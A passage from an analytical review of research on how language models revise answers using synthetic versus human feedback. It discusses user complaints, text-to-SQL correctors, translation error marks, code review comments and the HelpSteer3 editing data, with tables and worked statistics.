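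*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* also raises the concern that models trained on complete critiques may learn to follow them even when the critiques are wrong. Reinforcement learning offers some protection, because real teacher models do give bad hints and the student gets no reward for following one to a wrong answer. But this only teaches the student to check the suggested fix, not the claim that its answer needs fixing.

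Developers could address this by having the teacher sometimes object to right answers and rewarding the student for keeping them. They would have to limit these false objections, since a student that met too many might learn to ignore valid ones. By directly adjusting Qwen3 4B's internal state, Lee could stop it from abandoning right answers, but this also stopped it from correcting nearly all of its wrong ones. The model was answering without reasoning in these experiments, and the two tendencies may be easier to separate when it reasons first.

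### Repairs guided by real complaints

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) make the most direct comparison of synthetic and real feedback in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. For the synthetic cases, they took strong answers to 500 difficult requests, mostly about code, maths and logic, and had Gemini 3 Flash plant an error in each. Gemini swapped cause and effect, left out an essential detail, replaced a name or number, or reversed a piece of logic. In one example, it removed the condition from a database command meant to delete inactive accounts, so that the command deletes every account. They also had Gemini write a comment explaining the fix, and told it to keep the comment "short, casual, and slightly lazy".

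The real cases came from 1,000 logged conversations in which a user complained about an answer. Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3 8B, revised every flawed answer once with the user's comment and once without it. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision fixed the problem.

| Model and type of feedback | Issues resolved without feedback, % | Issues resolved with feedback, % | Uptake, points | Share of remaining failures recovered, % |
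|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, synthetic | 86.3 | 95.6 | 9.3 | 68 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real | 70 | 89 | 19 | 63 |
| Qwen3 8B, synthetic | 42.7 | 77.9 | 35.2 | 61 |
| Qwen3 8B, real | 26 | 53 | 27 | 36 |

(For Qwen on synthetic cases, the paper's detailed tables give 49.2% and 80.8% instead, which makes uptake 31.6 points and the share recovered about 62%.)

Both models resolved fewer issues in the real conversations. Worse comments from people may explain part of the drop, but the tasks also differ. A synthetic case is a strong answer with one planted error, while a real case may include an unclear request or an answer with several faults. Each model's score without feedback also fell by about 16 points, which differences in the comments could not have caused.

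Uptake is a better measure of how well the models used the comments. Gemini's uptake in points was higher for real feedback than for synthetic feedback, and its share recovered was nearly the same for both. Qwen's uptake was lower for real feedback on both measures, with its share recovered falling from 61% to 36%. Qwen, the smaller model, therefore seems to have more trouble with real feedback, though the real faults may simply have been harder for it to fix. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) makes the general point that when feedback may be unreliable, a poor revision doesn't show whether the critic or the reviser was at fault.

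The synthetic comments were short and casual, so they differed less in style from human critiques than synthetic feedback usually does. But the critic that wrote them had inserted the errors itself, so it had exact information about what was wrong. To test the effect of content separately, Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave the models weaker comments on a smaller set of synthetic cases.

| Issues resolved, % | No comment | "You are wrong" | Names the problem | Gives the fix |
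|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3 | 89.7 | 92.8 | 95.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 49.2 | 59.5 | 65.9 | 80.8 |

For both models, about a third of the benefit of comments came from being told that something was wrong. Qwen gained most when comments gave the fix rather than only naming the problem. But when the planted error was a swapped cause and effect, a vague, blunt remark such as "Makes no sense" lowered the share of cases Gemini resolved from 84.8% with no comment to 79.6%.

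Two limitations make the results on real feedback less certain. The first concerns the judge. Human annotators checked samples of its verdicts, and the researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The judge and the annotators had a kappa of 0.81 on the synthetic cases but only 0.24 on the real ones. If each had approved 80% of revisions, for example, a kappa of 0.24 would mean that they agreed 76% of the time, compared with 68% by chance. The percentages for real feedback are therefore rough estimates. The comparison between revisions could still hold if the judge's errors were random, but not if the judge tended to favour revisions that visibly echo the user's comment.

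The other limitation is that a model removed complaints that reflected one person's wishes, such as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan. Only 47.9% of the complaints passed this filter. The filter makes sense for finding improvements that would help everyone, but it leaves out the feedback that a model is least able to generate for itself. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well models respond to a person's tastes.

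### Judges that prefer the uncorrected answer

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which of the two revisions was better overall, without showing it the user's comment. The table's last column covers only cases where the revision with feedback resolved the issue and the other did not.

| Model and type of feedback | Judge prefers revision with feedback, % | Judge prefers revision without feedback, % | Judge prefers the only revision that resolved the issue, % |
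|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, synthetic | 27.2 | 37.8 | 54.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real | 32.5 | 55.4 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3 8B, synthetic | 51.2 | 34.3 | 80.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, real | 35.0 | 51.8 | 54.0 |

In the real conversations, the judge preferred Gemini's uncorrected revision in 62.8% of the cases where only the other revision had resolved the complaint. That figure depends on the same verdicts that agreed poorly with the human annotators, so some of the revisions counted as uncorrected may have resolved the complaint. The synthetic results are harder to dismiss because the planted errors were known, and the judge chose Gemini's corrected revision only 54.6% of the time.

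One explanation is that revisions made without feedback more often improve style, such as tone or formatting, and the judge rewards this. Another is that a model has trouble recognising corrections it could not have made. Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of revisions by Qwen and chose the corrected one 87.7% of the time when it could fix the error unaided, but 72.2% when it had needed feedback.

This could distort training. In the second stage of Hu and colleagues' method, a model scores its own drafts and revisions and learns from its preferences. If it used user comments in the same way, it might reject the corrections that depended most on the user's knowledge and learn to polish its answers instead. A checker with the right answer avoids this problem, but many requests have no such checker.

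The bias may also explain why earlier work was more pessimistic about user feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two collections of real conversations and sorted users' complaints into four types: repeating or rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out and correcting an error, and asking for clarification. In longer conversations, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback. Some of this feedback was a poor guide to quality, such as praise for a model that agreed to a harmful request.

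GPT-4o mini answered the original request again in two ways, once using the earlier answer and the user's complaint, and once from the request alone. A separate model trained to score answers then compared the two versions. In one of the collections, the version that used the complaint won 48% of comparisons when the scoring model was given the complaint, and 19% when it was not.

The 19% figure is low partly because the scorer saw only the user's first message. If a user asks for a summary and then complains that it is too long, a shorter version may look worse to a scorer who hasn't seen the complaint. But using the complaint gave no clear advantage even when the scorer could see it (48%). Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the evaluation, and their results on planted errors make this plausible. The two studies also used different baselines. In the earlier study, the fresh answer came from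 a stronger model that never saw the flawed draft, while the version with feedback may have kept some of the draft's other weaknesses. In the later study, both versions started from the same draft, which better isolates the effect of the comment.

Liu and colleagues then trained two small models, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B, on the rewritten answers. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short conversations, models trained on answers that used the complaints did better than models trained on fresh answers in three of four comparisons. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, they did worse in all four. Mistral scored 51.7 there after training on fresh answers to one set of requests, and 31.8 after training on answers that used the complaints. The researchers suggest that the models learned to guess at unspoken wishes and followed clear instructions less closely. A model judge also scored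 these tests, so the bias may have affected the results.

The two studies are therefore less contradictory than they seem. A user's complaint can help a model fix its current answer and still be a poor guide to how the model should answer other people. Neither team trained a model to read complaints and revise its drafts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did no training, and Liu and colleagues trained small models only on the finished answers.

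## Have models trained on synthetic feedback been tested on human feedback?

The clearest tests come from one narrow task, correcting database queries. Researchers trained models for this task partly on synthetic comments, then tested them on comments written by people. Neither Google DeepMind team tested its models on human comments. Synthetic comments in a human style seemed to help a little, while comments from fill-in templates helped in only some experiments. However, all the query-correcting models also trained on human comments, and none of the synthetic comments were self-generated.

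### A wrong query and a human comment

Text-to-SQL systems, or parsers, turn a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the language that most databases use. Elgohary, Hosseini and Awadallah (2020), in *Speak to your Parser*, introduced SPLASH, a dataset of wrong queries with written comments on how to fix them. In one example, a user wants all the locations whose names contain the word "film", and the parser writes:

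SELECT Address FROM LOCATIONS WHERE Location_Name LIKE '%film%'

This query finds the right locations but returns their addresses. The human comment is "Address is wrong. I want the name of the locations". The corrected query begins with SELECT Location_Name and is otherwise the same.

The wrong queries are real mistakes made by a parser called Seq2Struct. Ten crowd workers with no knowledge of SQL read each question alongside a plain-English explanation of the query, then wrote a short comment. Other workers paraphrased the comments to add variety. SPLASH contains 9,314 comments, including 962 for testing, and the test databases are not in the training data. In a sample of 200 comments, 81.5% fully described the fix. The others described part of it or reworded the question.

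The best corrector in the 2020 paper trained on these human comments and came to depend on them. It fixed 25.16% of the test queries, but only 5.6% when the researchers shuffled the comments so that queries received comments meant for other queries. That is worse than ignoring the comments and taking Seq2Struct's second choice, which is right 11.85% of the time.

### Practice on 50,000 template comments

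*NL-EDIT* (Elgohary, Meek and colleagues, 2021) added synthetic comments to the training data. A program took a correct query, broke it with up to four random edits, and filled in a template describing how to undo each one. For example, if the program had replaced a column, the comment might be "you should find [original column] instead". The researchers based the 26 kinds of edit and the templates on SPLASH's training examples, so even these comments were partly based on human feedback.

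The NL-EDIT corrector, trained on 50,000 template comments and then on SPLASH's 7,481 human training comments, fixed 41.17% of the test queries. A corrector trained for the same number of steps on human comments alone fixed 35.01%.

The extra six points may have little to do with reading comments. The researchers also trained a version that never saw a comment, in training or in testing, and it fixed 19.81% of the queries. Further training on SPLASH added less than a point to what this version had learned from the synthetic examples. Parsers repeat some mistakes, and a corrector can learn to fix these from the question and the explanation of the query. The 50,000 synthetic examples therefore gave practice in repairing queries as well as in following comments.

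To separate the two effects, we would need one more score. Let R be the percentage of queries that a corrector would fix without comments after training only on SPLASH. Uptake of human comments is then

With synthetic practice: 41.17 − 19.81 = 21.36 points

Without synthetic practice: 35.01 − R

Synthetic practice raised uptake only if R is above 13.65%. If uptake is measured as a share of the remaining failures, the threshold is about 11.4%. The paper does not report R. Seq2Struct's second choice gives 11.85% with no corrector, so R could plausibly fall on either side of the higher threshold. The comparison is also approximate, because the 19.81% comes from a separately trained model, not from the same corrector with the comment removed.

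### Simulated comments that sound like people

Correctors do worse on mistakes from a parser they were not trained on. NL-EDIT fixed about 41% of Seq2Struct's errors but only 28% of those from EditSQL, a more accurate parser. Yan, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Simulate Natural Language Feedback for Interactive Semantic Parsing*, tried to address this drop by generating synthetic feedback on EditSQL's mistakes.

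The simulator was a version of T5, an older Google language model, trained on SPLASH's human comments. It received the question, an explanation of the wrong query and a template description of the changes needed. It learned to write the comment a person would have written, in effect paraphrasing the template into more natural English.

One of their examples asks how many dogs went through any treatments. The wrong query counts the rows in a table of breeds. It needs to use the treatments table and count different dogs instead of rows. The template comment gives both changes in full. The human comment, "Change breeds table with treatments table", leaves out the second. The simulator's comment includes both in smoother language, telling the corrector to "use treatments table and also find the number of distinct dog id".

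The simulator wrote comments on about 2,400 of EditSQL's mistakes. Yan and colleagues then trained three correctors, also based on T5. One used only SPLASH's human comments, another used those plus the simulated comments, and the third used the human comments plus template comments on the same EditSQL mistakes. They tested all three on human comments about both parsers' mistakes.

| Result with human comments, % | Human training comments only | Template comments added | Simulated comments added |
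|---|---|---|---|
| EditSQL errors, fully fixed | 25.70 | 25.70 | 29.22 |
| EditSQL errors, partial progress | 23.23 | 15.68 | 23.99 |
| EditSQL errors, made worse | 23.23 | 26.05 | 19.71 |
| Seq2Struct errors, fully fixed | 31.15 | 31.15 | 33.10 |
| Seq2Struct errors, partial progress | 38.26 | 37.68 | 41.60 |
| Seq2Struct errors, made worse | 12.30 | 14.82 | 11.49 |

Simulated comments raised the share of fully fixed queries by 3.52 percentage points for EditSQL and 1.95 for Seq2Struct. Template comments did not change either share.

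Partial progress gives credit for queries that are closer to correct but still wrong. For each query it is

Progress = (edits needed before − edits needed after) / edits needed before

and the table shows the average. A query that needed four edits and now needs one scores 75%. A query that needed one edit and now needs three scores −200%, so a few badly damaged queries can pull the average down a long way. Template comments lowered progress on EditSQL's errors by 7.55 points, but the share of queries made worse rose by only 2.82 points, or about eight queries. If each of the eight scored −200% instead of zero, they would account for 5.6 of the 7.55 points. (The paper prints 23.23 for both progress and the share made worse in the first column, so one of them may be a misprint.)

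Yan and colleagues report improvements of 5 to 8 points on measures of partial correction for EditSQL. Those figures match the gains over template comments. Compared with human comments alone, simulated comments raised progress by less than a point.

### Could the gain be chance?

The percentages fit a test set of 284 EditSQL errors, which would make the gain of 3.52 points ten queries. The gain on Seq2Struct's errors is 17 queries out of 870. If the correctors had been tested on separate samples, the standard error of the difference would be

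√( p1(1 − p1)/n + p2(1 − p2)/n )

where p1 and p2 are the two success rates and n is the number of queries. This comes to about 3.7 points for EditSQL and 2.2 for Seq2Struct, so each gain is slightly smaller than one standard error.

The formula overstates the uncertainty in one way, because the correctors worked on the same queries. A net gain of ten would be fairly convincing if the new corrector had fixed 12 queries that the other missed and missed two that the other fixed, but much less so if those counts were 40 and 30. The paper does not give this breakdown. The formula understates it in another way, because SPLASH's 962 test comments concern only 325 different wrong queries, so many of the test cases are closely related. Each corrector was also trained only once, and another run with a different random seed might have given a different result.

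The gain appears on both test sets and on every measure in the table, which makes a real effect more likely than a gain on only one test set would. However, a single lucky training run could also raise every measure.

### What the templates control for

Adding training examples can improve a corrector even if it ignores the comments, because the new examples contain more of EditSQL's mistakes and their repairs. Yan and colleagues identify error patterns that are rare in SPLASH but present in EditSQL's training mistakes. Their corrector fixed one such error only after they added the simulated examples.

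The template comments help rule out this explanation because they accompanied the same wrong queries and right answers. A corrector that ignored comments would have learned the same amount from both sets, so the 3.52-point difference between them must come from the comments, unless it is chance.

Yan and colleagues suspect that templates hurt because they describe errors differently from real users. Completeness may also matter, because the templates list every change and a corrector could learn to make only the changes it is told to make. Such a corrector would fail with the human comment on the dogs query, which mentions only one of the two changes. The simulator sometimes leaves changes out too, so its comments resemble human ones in both style and content, and the experiment can't separate the effect of style from that of completeness.

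Templates did better in NL-EDIT, where they may have produced a gain of six points. That experiment used about 20 times as many synthetic comments, and its corrector finished training on human comments alone, whereas Yan and colleagues added their synthetic comments to the human training set. Elgohary and colleagues had found in early tests that training on synthetic comments first worked better than mixing the two kinds. Finishing on human comments may let a corrector keep what it has learned about repairing queries while it adjusts to how people write.

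However, Yan and colleagues never tested their correctors without comments, so the control provides no retry baseline, and we can't tell whether training on simulated comments made the correctors better at using human ones. The training might have made them better at following what people wrote, or at working out what people left out. Both would help a user, but only the first is clearly a better use of the comment.

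### When human comments are scarce

Yan and colleagues also tested what happens when a developer has only a few human comments. They kept 5, 10 or 20% of SPLASH's training set, which left between 268 and 1,639 human comments. They trained a simulator on these comments and had it write comments for the rest of the training examples.

Even with the smallest set, the resulting corrector did about as well as one trained on all the human comments. More human comments generally improved both the simulator and the corrector. Template comments also helped in these experiments, though less than simulated ones.

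It makes sense for templates to help here and not in the full experiment. A T5 model trained on 268 comments is still learning what a comment is for, and a stiffly worded example such as "find this column in place of that one" can teach it that. A model trained on 6,829 human comments has already learned this and mostly needs to learn how people express themselves, which templates can't teach.

This is the paper's most encouraging result for developers because it suggests that a few hundred human comments can help a lot if a simulator learns from them. But the corrector still had the right answer to every training query, including those with simulated comments. The method saves the work of writing comments but doesn't help with tasks where the right answers are also missing.

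### How far this is from self-generated feedback

The experiment differs from training on self-generated feedback in several ways, and most of them make transfer to human feedback easier. Even if the result shows that training on synthetic feedback transfers to human feedback, it may not hold when models generate their own.

The simulator had learned from people to imitate the style of the same group of crowd workers whose comments appeared in the test, so the training and test comments were unusually alike. A model critiquing its own draft has no such group to imitate, and its critiques may not resemble what any particular user would write.

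Every training mix also included human comments, with the smallest share at 5%. Neither paper reports how well a corrector handles human comments after training only on synthetic ones. A small amount of human data might be enough to teach a corrector how people write, in which case it would not have to learn to use human comments from synthetic ones alone.

The simulator was also a privileged teacher, because it worked from a description of the changes needed to correct the query. The corrector could therefore gain more from using the simulator's comments than a model can from using its own critiques. The corrector also didn't write the wrong queries, so the training gave it no practice in revising its own work.

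The models were also small. Today's models are pretrained on a great deal of human argument and correction, so they probably have less to learn about how people phrase comments. This could shrink both the benefit of simulated comments and the harm from templates. The test set was also cleaner than real use. Yan and colleagues dropped about a tenth of SPLASH, the cases in which a query needed a whole subquery added or removed, because the human comments on them were so unreliable (one read only "don't repeat").

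*Continual Learning of Domain Knowledge from Human Feedback in Text-to-SQL* (2025) uses GPT-4o in place of a human, despite its title. GPT-4o is given the correct query, compares it with each attempt and explains what to change, for up to 25 steps. The experiment therefore can't show how the system would respond to a database user, who wouldn't normally have the correct query.

### Marked errors in translations

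Translation would be well suited to a direct test because professional annotators already mark errors in machine translations. Under a common scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), they highlight the faulty words and label each error's type and severity.

*Guiding Large Language Models to Post-Edit Machine Translation with Error Annotations* (Ki and Carpuat, 2024) turned these marks into short comments. In the paper's example, the English sentence is "The newer items are bagged only", and the German translation says roughly that new items are only provided with luggage. The comment reports a major mistranslation at "mit Gepäck versehen" ("provided with luggage"). A person found the error, but a template supplied the wording, so the comment gives the correcting model the location of the problem without the variety of human phrasing.

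They first gave Llama 2 models the comments without any training. The comments worked about as well as a general request to improve the translation, so uptake was close to zero. Comments based on automatic error detectors did about as well as those based on human marks, even though the detectors' marks overlapped with the human ones in only 12 to 21% of cases in samples of 200 translations. If such different comments produce similar translations, the models were probably making little use of either.

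Ki and Carpuat then trained one version of the 7B model to revise translations using human marks, and another to revise them using only the general request. The table gives scores from COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| COMET score | Chinese to English | English to German | English to Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original translation | 70 | 69 | 73 |
| Trained and tested without marks | 72 | 74 | 74 |
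| Trained and tested with human marks | 76 | 79 | 80 |

The model with human marks scored 4 to 6 points higher than the model without them. Since the marks had made little difference before training, this suggests that training raised uptake. (Training isn't the only way to get good results, though. The untrained model also reached 79 in German and Russian when its prompt included ten worked examples.)

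This is close to the comparison needed to answer the question, because it has a control with no specific feedback. But the marks came from people in both training and testing. Ki and Carpuat also had automatic marks but left training on them for future work. Training a third model on the automatic marks and testing it on the human ones would have directly tested transfer from synthetic feedback.

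*xTower* (Treviso, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2024) combined human and synthetic feedback. The training set contained 33,442 translations in which people had marked the errors. GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each error and a corrected translation, and the xTower model learned to produce both. At test time, xTower receives a translation with its errors marked, explains them and writes a correction. The critique is therefore only partly self-generated, since the error locations come from outside the model.

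xTower was tested with error marks from people and from an automatic detector. For English to German, the original translations scored 78.4 on COMET, and the corrections scored 81.3 with either kind of mark. With human marks, the corrections scored slightly higher for Chinese to English (79.4 against 79.0) and slightly lower for Hebrew to English (77.7 against 78.5). A model trained on human marks can therefore also work with a detector's, even though the detector marked about 56% more errors than people did.

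xTower was trained on human marks and then given automatic ones, the reverse of the case that matters here. The experiment also has no matching retry baseline. TowerInstruct, a related model, translated the German sentences from scratch and scored 82.2, higher than xTower's corrections. So the improvement over the original translations doesn't show that xTower made good use of the marks.

More recent translation systems can use feedback without being trained to do so. Wang and Wu (2026), in *Diagnose, Then Repair*, had Claude Opus 4.5 diagnose the errors in a translation and a second model repair only those errors. With the best prompt and repair model, the COMET score for English to German rose from 86.39 to 89.93. The diagnoses agreed well with human marks, but none of the feedback given to the second model was written by people.

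### Reviewers' comments on code

Programmers reviewing one another's code at work have written huge numbers of comments that ask for specific changes. A researcher could train a corrector on synthetic reviews and test it on these human comments. The studies below combine synthetic and human reviews in other ways.

*Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation* (2025) trained CodeLlama 7B, a small open model, to revise code in response to human reviewers' comments. It then used this corrector to score synthetic comments from a second model, the critic, which learned to write comments that led to good revisions. This second step improves the critic and uses the corrector only for scoring.

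Another approach is to make human comments easier for a model to use. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Curated Code Reviews* (2025) compares reviewers' original comments with versions rewritten by a language model. The same model revised the code with each version, without any special training. This comparison can show how much a comment's wording affects a model's revisions, but not the effect of training on synthetic comments. A follow-up, *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026), aims to improve the comments while keeping the variety in how people write.

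The process also changes what counts as human feedback. Before any rewriting, the researchers discarded 5,895 comments as irrelevant, including "This is gross" and "Same here etc :)", though a colleague might have understood both. About a quarter of the original comments asked for clarification, so a corrector trained only on requests for changes would often have received a question instead.

*Code Review Without Borders* (2025) compares training on synthetic data alone with training on real data. GPT-4o translated Java code changes into C++ to create the synthetic examples, and a model called CodeBERT learned from them to predict which changes needed a review. It reached 65% accuracy on real C++ code, and a version trained on real examples did better on every measure. But CodeBERT only classifies changes and doesn't read comments or revise code, so the result is limited evidence about correctors.

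### The closest tests side by side

None of these experiments isolates the effect of self-generated feedback. Only the database experiments add synthetic comments to a corrector's training data and measure the effect using human comments, and their training data also includes human comments. The translation experiments are in the table because they also test trained correctors on human feedback.

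| Experiment | Feedback in training | Feedback in testing | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elgohary and colleagues, NL-EDIT | 50,000 template comments, then human comments | Human comments | Training on human comments only | 35.01% → 41.17% fixed |
| Yan and colleagues, EditSQL errors | Human comments and about 2,400 simulated ones | Human comments | Training on human comments only | 25.70% → 29.22% fixed |
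| Yan and colleagues, EditSQL errors | Human comments and template comments | Human comments | Training on human comments only | 25.70% → 25.70% fixed |
| Ki and Carpuat | Human error marks | Human error marks | Training and testing without marks | 4 to 6 COMET points higher |
| Treviso and colleagues | Human error marks with GPT-4 explanations | Human error marks | Original translations | 0.2 to 2.9 COMET points higher |

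## What happens when a corrector meets a kind of feedback it was not trained on?

Two programming models got worse at using expert comments after training on simpler feedback, which suggests that a corrector can become too specialised. However, the loss was smaller when the models revised stored drafts instead of their own. More evidence exists for correctors that trained on human critiques and then received model-written ones. Their revisions were usually worse with the model-written critiques, at least partly because those critiques were worse.

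### From novice comments to expert ones

*CONVCODEWORLD* (Han, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on 1,140 Python problems. If a program failed, the model received feedback and revised the program, for up to ten turns. The feedback always included compiler messages, which report errors such as a missing bracket. It could also include the results of some or all of the tests, and a comment from GPT-4o playing a novice or an expert.

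The novice mostly repeats the error report. The expert is a privileged teacher because it compares the program with a correct one, and it explains what to change. In one example, a function sorts a list of numbers in the wrong order. The novice pastes in the failed test and remarks that the list is in descending order, while the expert traces the fault to a single comparison sign.

One of the tested models, ReflectionCoder, comes in two sizes, with 33 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. Its developers started from DeepSeek-Coder and, according to Han and colleagues, trained it to repair programs using full test results and novice comments. Comparing the two models therefore shows how this training changed ReflectionCoder's use of familiar and unfamiliar feedback.

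| Problems solved within ten turns, % | DeepSeek-Coder 33B | ReflectionCoder 33B | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | ReflectionCoder 6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler messages only | 41.6 | 41.6 | 35.2 | 37.4 |
| All test results | 46.1 | 44.9 | 37.5 | 40.7 |
| All test results and novice comments, as in training | 56.6 | 57.2 | 48.2 | 50.4 |
| Expert comments | 85.4 | 81.4 | 82.8 | 79.1 |
| Expert comments and all test results | 85.6 | 84.2 | 83.1 | 78.9 |

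ReflectionCoder did slightly better than DeepSeek-Coder at both model sizes when given the familiar mix of feedback. It did worse when given expert comments, by 4.0 points at the larger size and 3.7 at the smaller.

The first row is the closest to a retry baseline, because compiler messages rarely explain why a program gives the wrong result. It is a weak baseline, since none of these four models improved on its first attempt in that condition. But the smaller ReflectionCoder was 2.2 points ahead there, before it received any useful feedback, and its lead with the familiar mix is also 2.2 points. Training therefore improved the programs it wrote but not its use of the feedback it was trained on.

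Measured against the same row, uptake of expert comments fell from 43.8 points to 39.8 at the larger size and from 47.6 to 41.7 at the smaller. As a share of the remaining failures, it fell from 75% to 68% at the larger size and from 73% to 67% at the smaller.

Han and colleagues conclude that training on one combination of feedback can make a model worse at using others. If the training had damaged the model in general, its scores should have dropped with every kind of feedback, including the combination it was trained on. A novice comment adds little to the test results, so a corrector may learn to rely on the results and largely ignore the comment. That habit would hurt its corrections when an expert comment contains the fix. Training on comments that are too uniform might also explain why template comments did not help the database correctors in Yan and colleagues' main experiment.

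If ReflectionCoder had come to depend on test results, adding them to the expert comments should help it catch up. The gap narrowed from 4.0 points to 1.4 at the larger size but widened slightly at the smaller size, from 3.7 to 4.2.

### Reasons to doubt the specialisation

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the losses of about 46 and 42 problems out of 1,140. Each loss is more than two standard errors, even if we treat the models' results as separate samples. The larger model's gain on the familiar mix is only about seven problems, so it could easily be luck. Two models are also a small sample, especially since the same developers trained both.

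Other kinds of training can produce a similar pattern. DeepSeek trained a version of Llama 3.3 70B on examples of long reasoning. With full test results, it solved 72.7% of the problems, compared with 67.7% for the original. With expert comments alone, it solved 82.0%, compared with 84.6%. That training was meant to improve reasoning, so a model can apparently get worse at using expert comments without specialising in simpler ones. The pattern is not universal, since a version of Qwen2.5 32B that DeepSeek trained the same way solved more problems than the original with most combinations of feedback.

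A second test by Han and colleagues, ConvCodeBench, raises a more serious doubt. In their main test, each model revises its own drafts, so GPT-4o comments on different programs for each model. In ConvCodeBench, every model revises the same stored drafts from another model and reads the same stored comments.

When CodeLlama 7B, a weaker model, wrote the drafts, ReflectionCoder's gap behind DeepSeek-Coder on expert comments shrank to 1.0 point at the larger size and 2.0 points at the smaller. ReflectionCoder also trailed on the familiar mix, by 1.8 and 1.3 points respectively. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, and they are not evidence that the training favoured familiar feedback.

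Two other sets of stored drafts add little evidence. With drafts by DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, the two larger models tied at 86.8% on expert comments. With drafts by GPT-4, all 16 models scored between 91.2% and 92.2%, including CodeLlama 7B, which scored only 61.7% with its own drafts. Those scores mostly reflect the quality of GPT-4's drafts, so they can't show which models use comments well.

The main test may therefore have penalised ReflectionCoder for writing drafts that were harder to repair. But the stored drafts in ConvCodeBench could also hide a real weakness, because a model that misreads a comment gets a new draft from the other model on the next turn, while in the main test it has to work from its own bad revision.

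The comments were also simulated. Two people compared samples of GPT-4o's simulated expert comments with real users' messages from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. They rated 55% of the simulated comments and 35% of the real ones as helpful, and found that 25% of the simulated comments and 30% of the real ones were like a human expert's. The experiment therefore involves a change from one kind of simulated comment to another. A real expert's comments might cause a larger or smaller loss.

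### An editor trained on human comments

Some researchers have studied the opposite change, training a corrector on human critiques and then giving it critiques written by a model. This change may be easier for the corrector, because thousands of people write in more varied ways than one model does. If so, a small drop in performance would not show that a corrector trained on one model's critiques could adapt to human ones.

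*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected feedback from more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries. For each model-written answer, three to five people each wrote a comment of two to ten sentences, beginning with an overall verdict such as "The response is mostly helpful". The rules prohibited them from using language models. Other annotators then edited some answers to follow the comments. This produced comments on 81,642 answers and edited versions of 14,461.

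The researchers trained two versions of Llama 3.3 70B to imitate this data. The feedback model learned to write comments like the annotators', and the edit model learned to revise a draft using up to three comments. They then trained the edit model with a round of reinforcement learning.

That second round was necessary because the edit model had been returning about 30% of drafts unchanged, even when the comments pointed out clear faults. Wang and colleagues suspect that it had learned to copy because human editors keep most of a draft, so a model that copies the whole draft gets most of the words right. They trained a scoring model to prefer good edits over unchanged copies and over edits that ignored the comments. They then rewarded the edit model according to those scores, which stopped the copying.

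The unchanged drafts came after feedback in a familiar style. So if a corrector ignores an unfamiliar kind of comment, it may be because it tends to copy its draft whatever the feedback, not because the style is unfamiliar.

Another model, Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B, wrote the drafts for the main comparison. The researchers tried using the trained models, instead of the drafting model itself, to give feedback and make edits. The scores are from Arena Hard, a set of difficult requests where a model judges the responses.

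| Feedback written by | Draft edited by | Arena Hard score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one | No one | 85.0 | 83.5 to 86.5 |
| Trained feedback model | Trained edit model | 87.0 | 85.5 to 88.7 |
| Drafting model | Drafting model | 84.6 | 83.1 to 85.8 |
| Trained feedback model | Drafting model | 85.4 | 83.8 to 86.8 |
| Drafting model | Trained edit model | Not tested | |

The two trained models together had the highest score, but its interval overlaps with all the others. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which has easier requests, the pair scored 62.8. The drafting model scored 64.6 when it wrote its own feedback and edits, and 66.2 when it edited using the trained model's feedback. Training on human comments may help with difficult requests, but these results are not strong evidence that it does.

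Wang and colleagues did not test how an editor trained on human comments handles a model's self-written critiques. They judged this impractical because the critiques were three to four times as long as the comments the editor had trained on, and differed substantially from them. This suggests that they expected unfamiliar feedback to be a problem.

The length of the feedback may be less of an obstacle than they feared. In a later experiment, they increased the number of useful comments per draft from about two to 16, and the Arena Hard score rose from 87.0 to 89.0. The human comments averaged about 440 characters, so if the editor read all 16 together, it had about 7,000 characters of feedback, more than in three self-written critiques. The content could still be a problem, because the self-written critiques were often requests for more detail. When the drafting model followed its own feedback,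 the average answer grew from about 2,200 characters to 3,600.

The researchers also trained an editor on the same drafts and edits without any comments, which is close to a retry baseline. Before reinforcement learning, this editor scored 84.5 on Arena Hard, while the matching editor with comments scored 86.4. On AlpacaEval, which has easier requests, the editor without comments did better, scoring 67.4 against 64.4. Uptake was therefore 1.9 points on Arena Hard and −3.0 on AlpacaEval, so comments did not always help even when their style was familiar.

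Real users might also give this editor bad advice, which it had little practice in rejecting. For each answer, the researchers kept only the three comments that agreed most about its overall quality, because outliers tended to be mistaken. They also removed comments that human editors seemed to have ignored, so that the model would learn to apply every comment it received.

### Worse critiques or unfamiliar ones?

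When a corrector trained on human critiques does worse with model-written ones, the critiques may simply be worse. They may also be good critiques that the corrector has not learned to read. A model that has not trained on either kind can help separate these explanations, because any difference in its scores should come mostly from the critiques themselves:

Cost of unfamiliarity = [A_human(trained) − A_synthetic(trained)] − [A_human(base) − A_synthetic(base)]

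Suppose, with invented figures, that the base model scores 60 after revising with human critiques and 50 with synthetic ones, while the trained corrector scores 75 and 58. Switching from human to synthetic critiques lowers the base model's score by 10 points and the corrector's by 17. The corrector's extra 7-point drop may come from its unfamiliarity with synthetic critiques. It may also come from the corrector's greater reliance on critiques, which makes bad ones more damaging.

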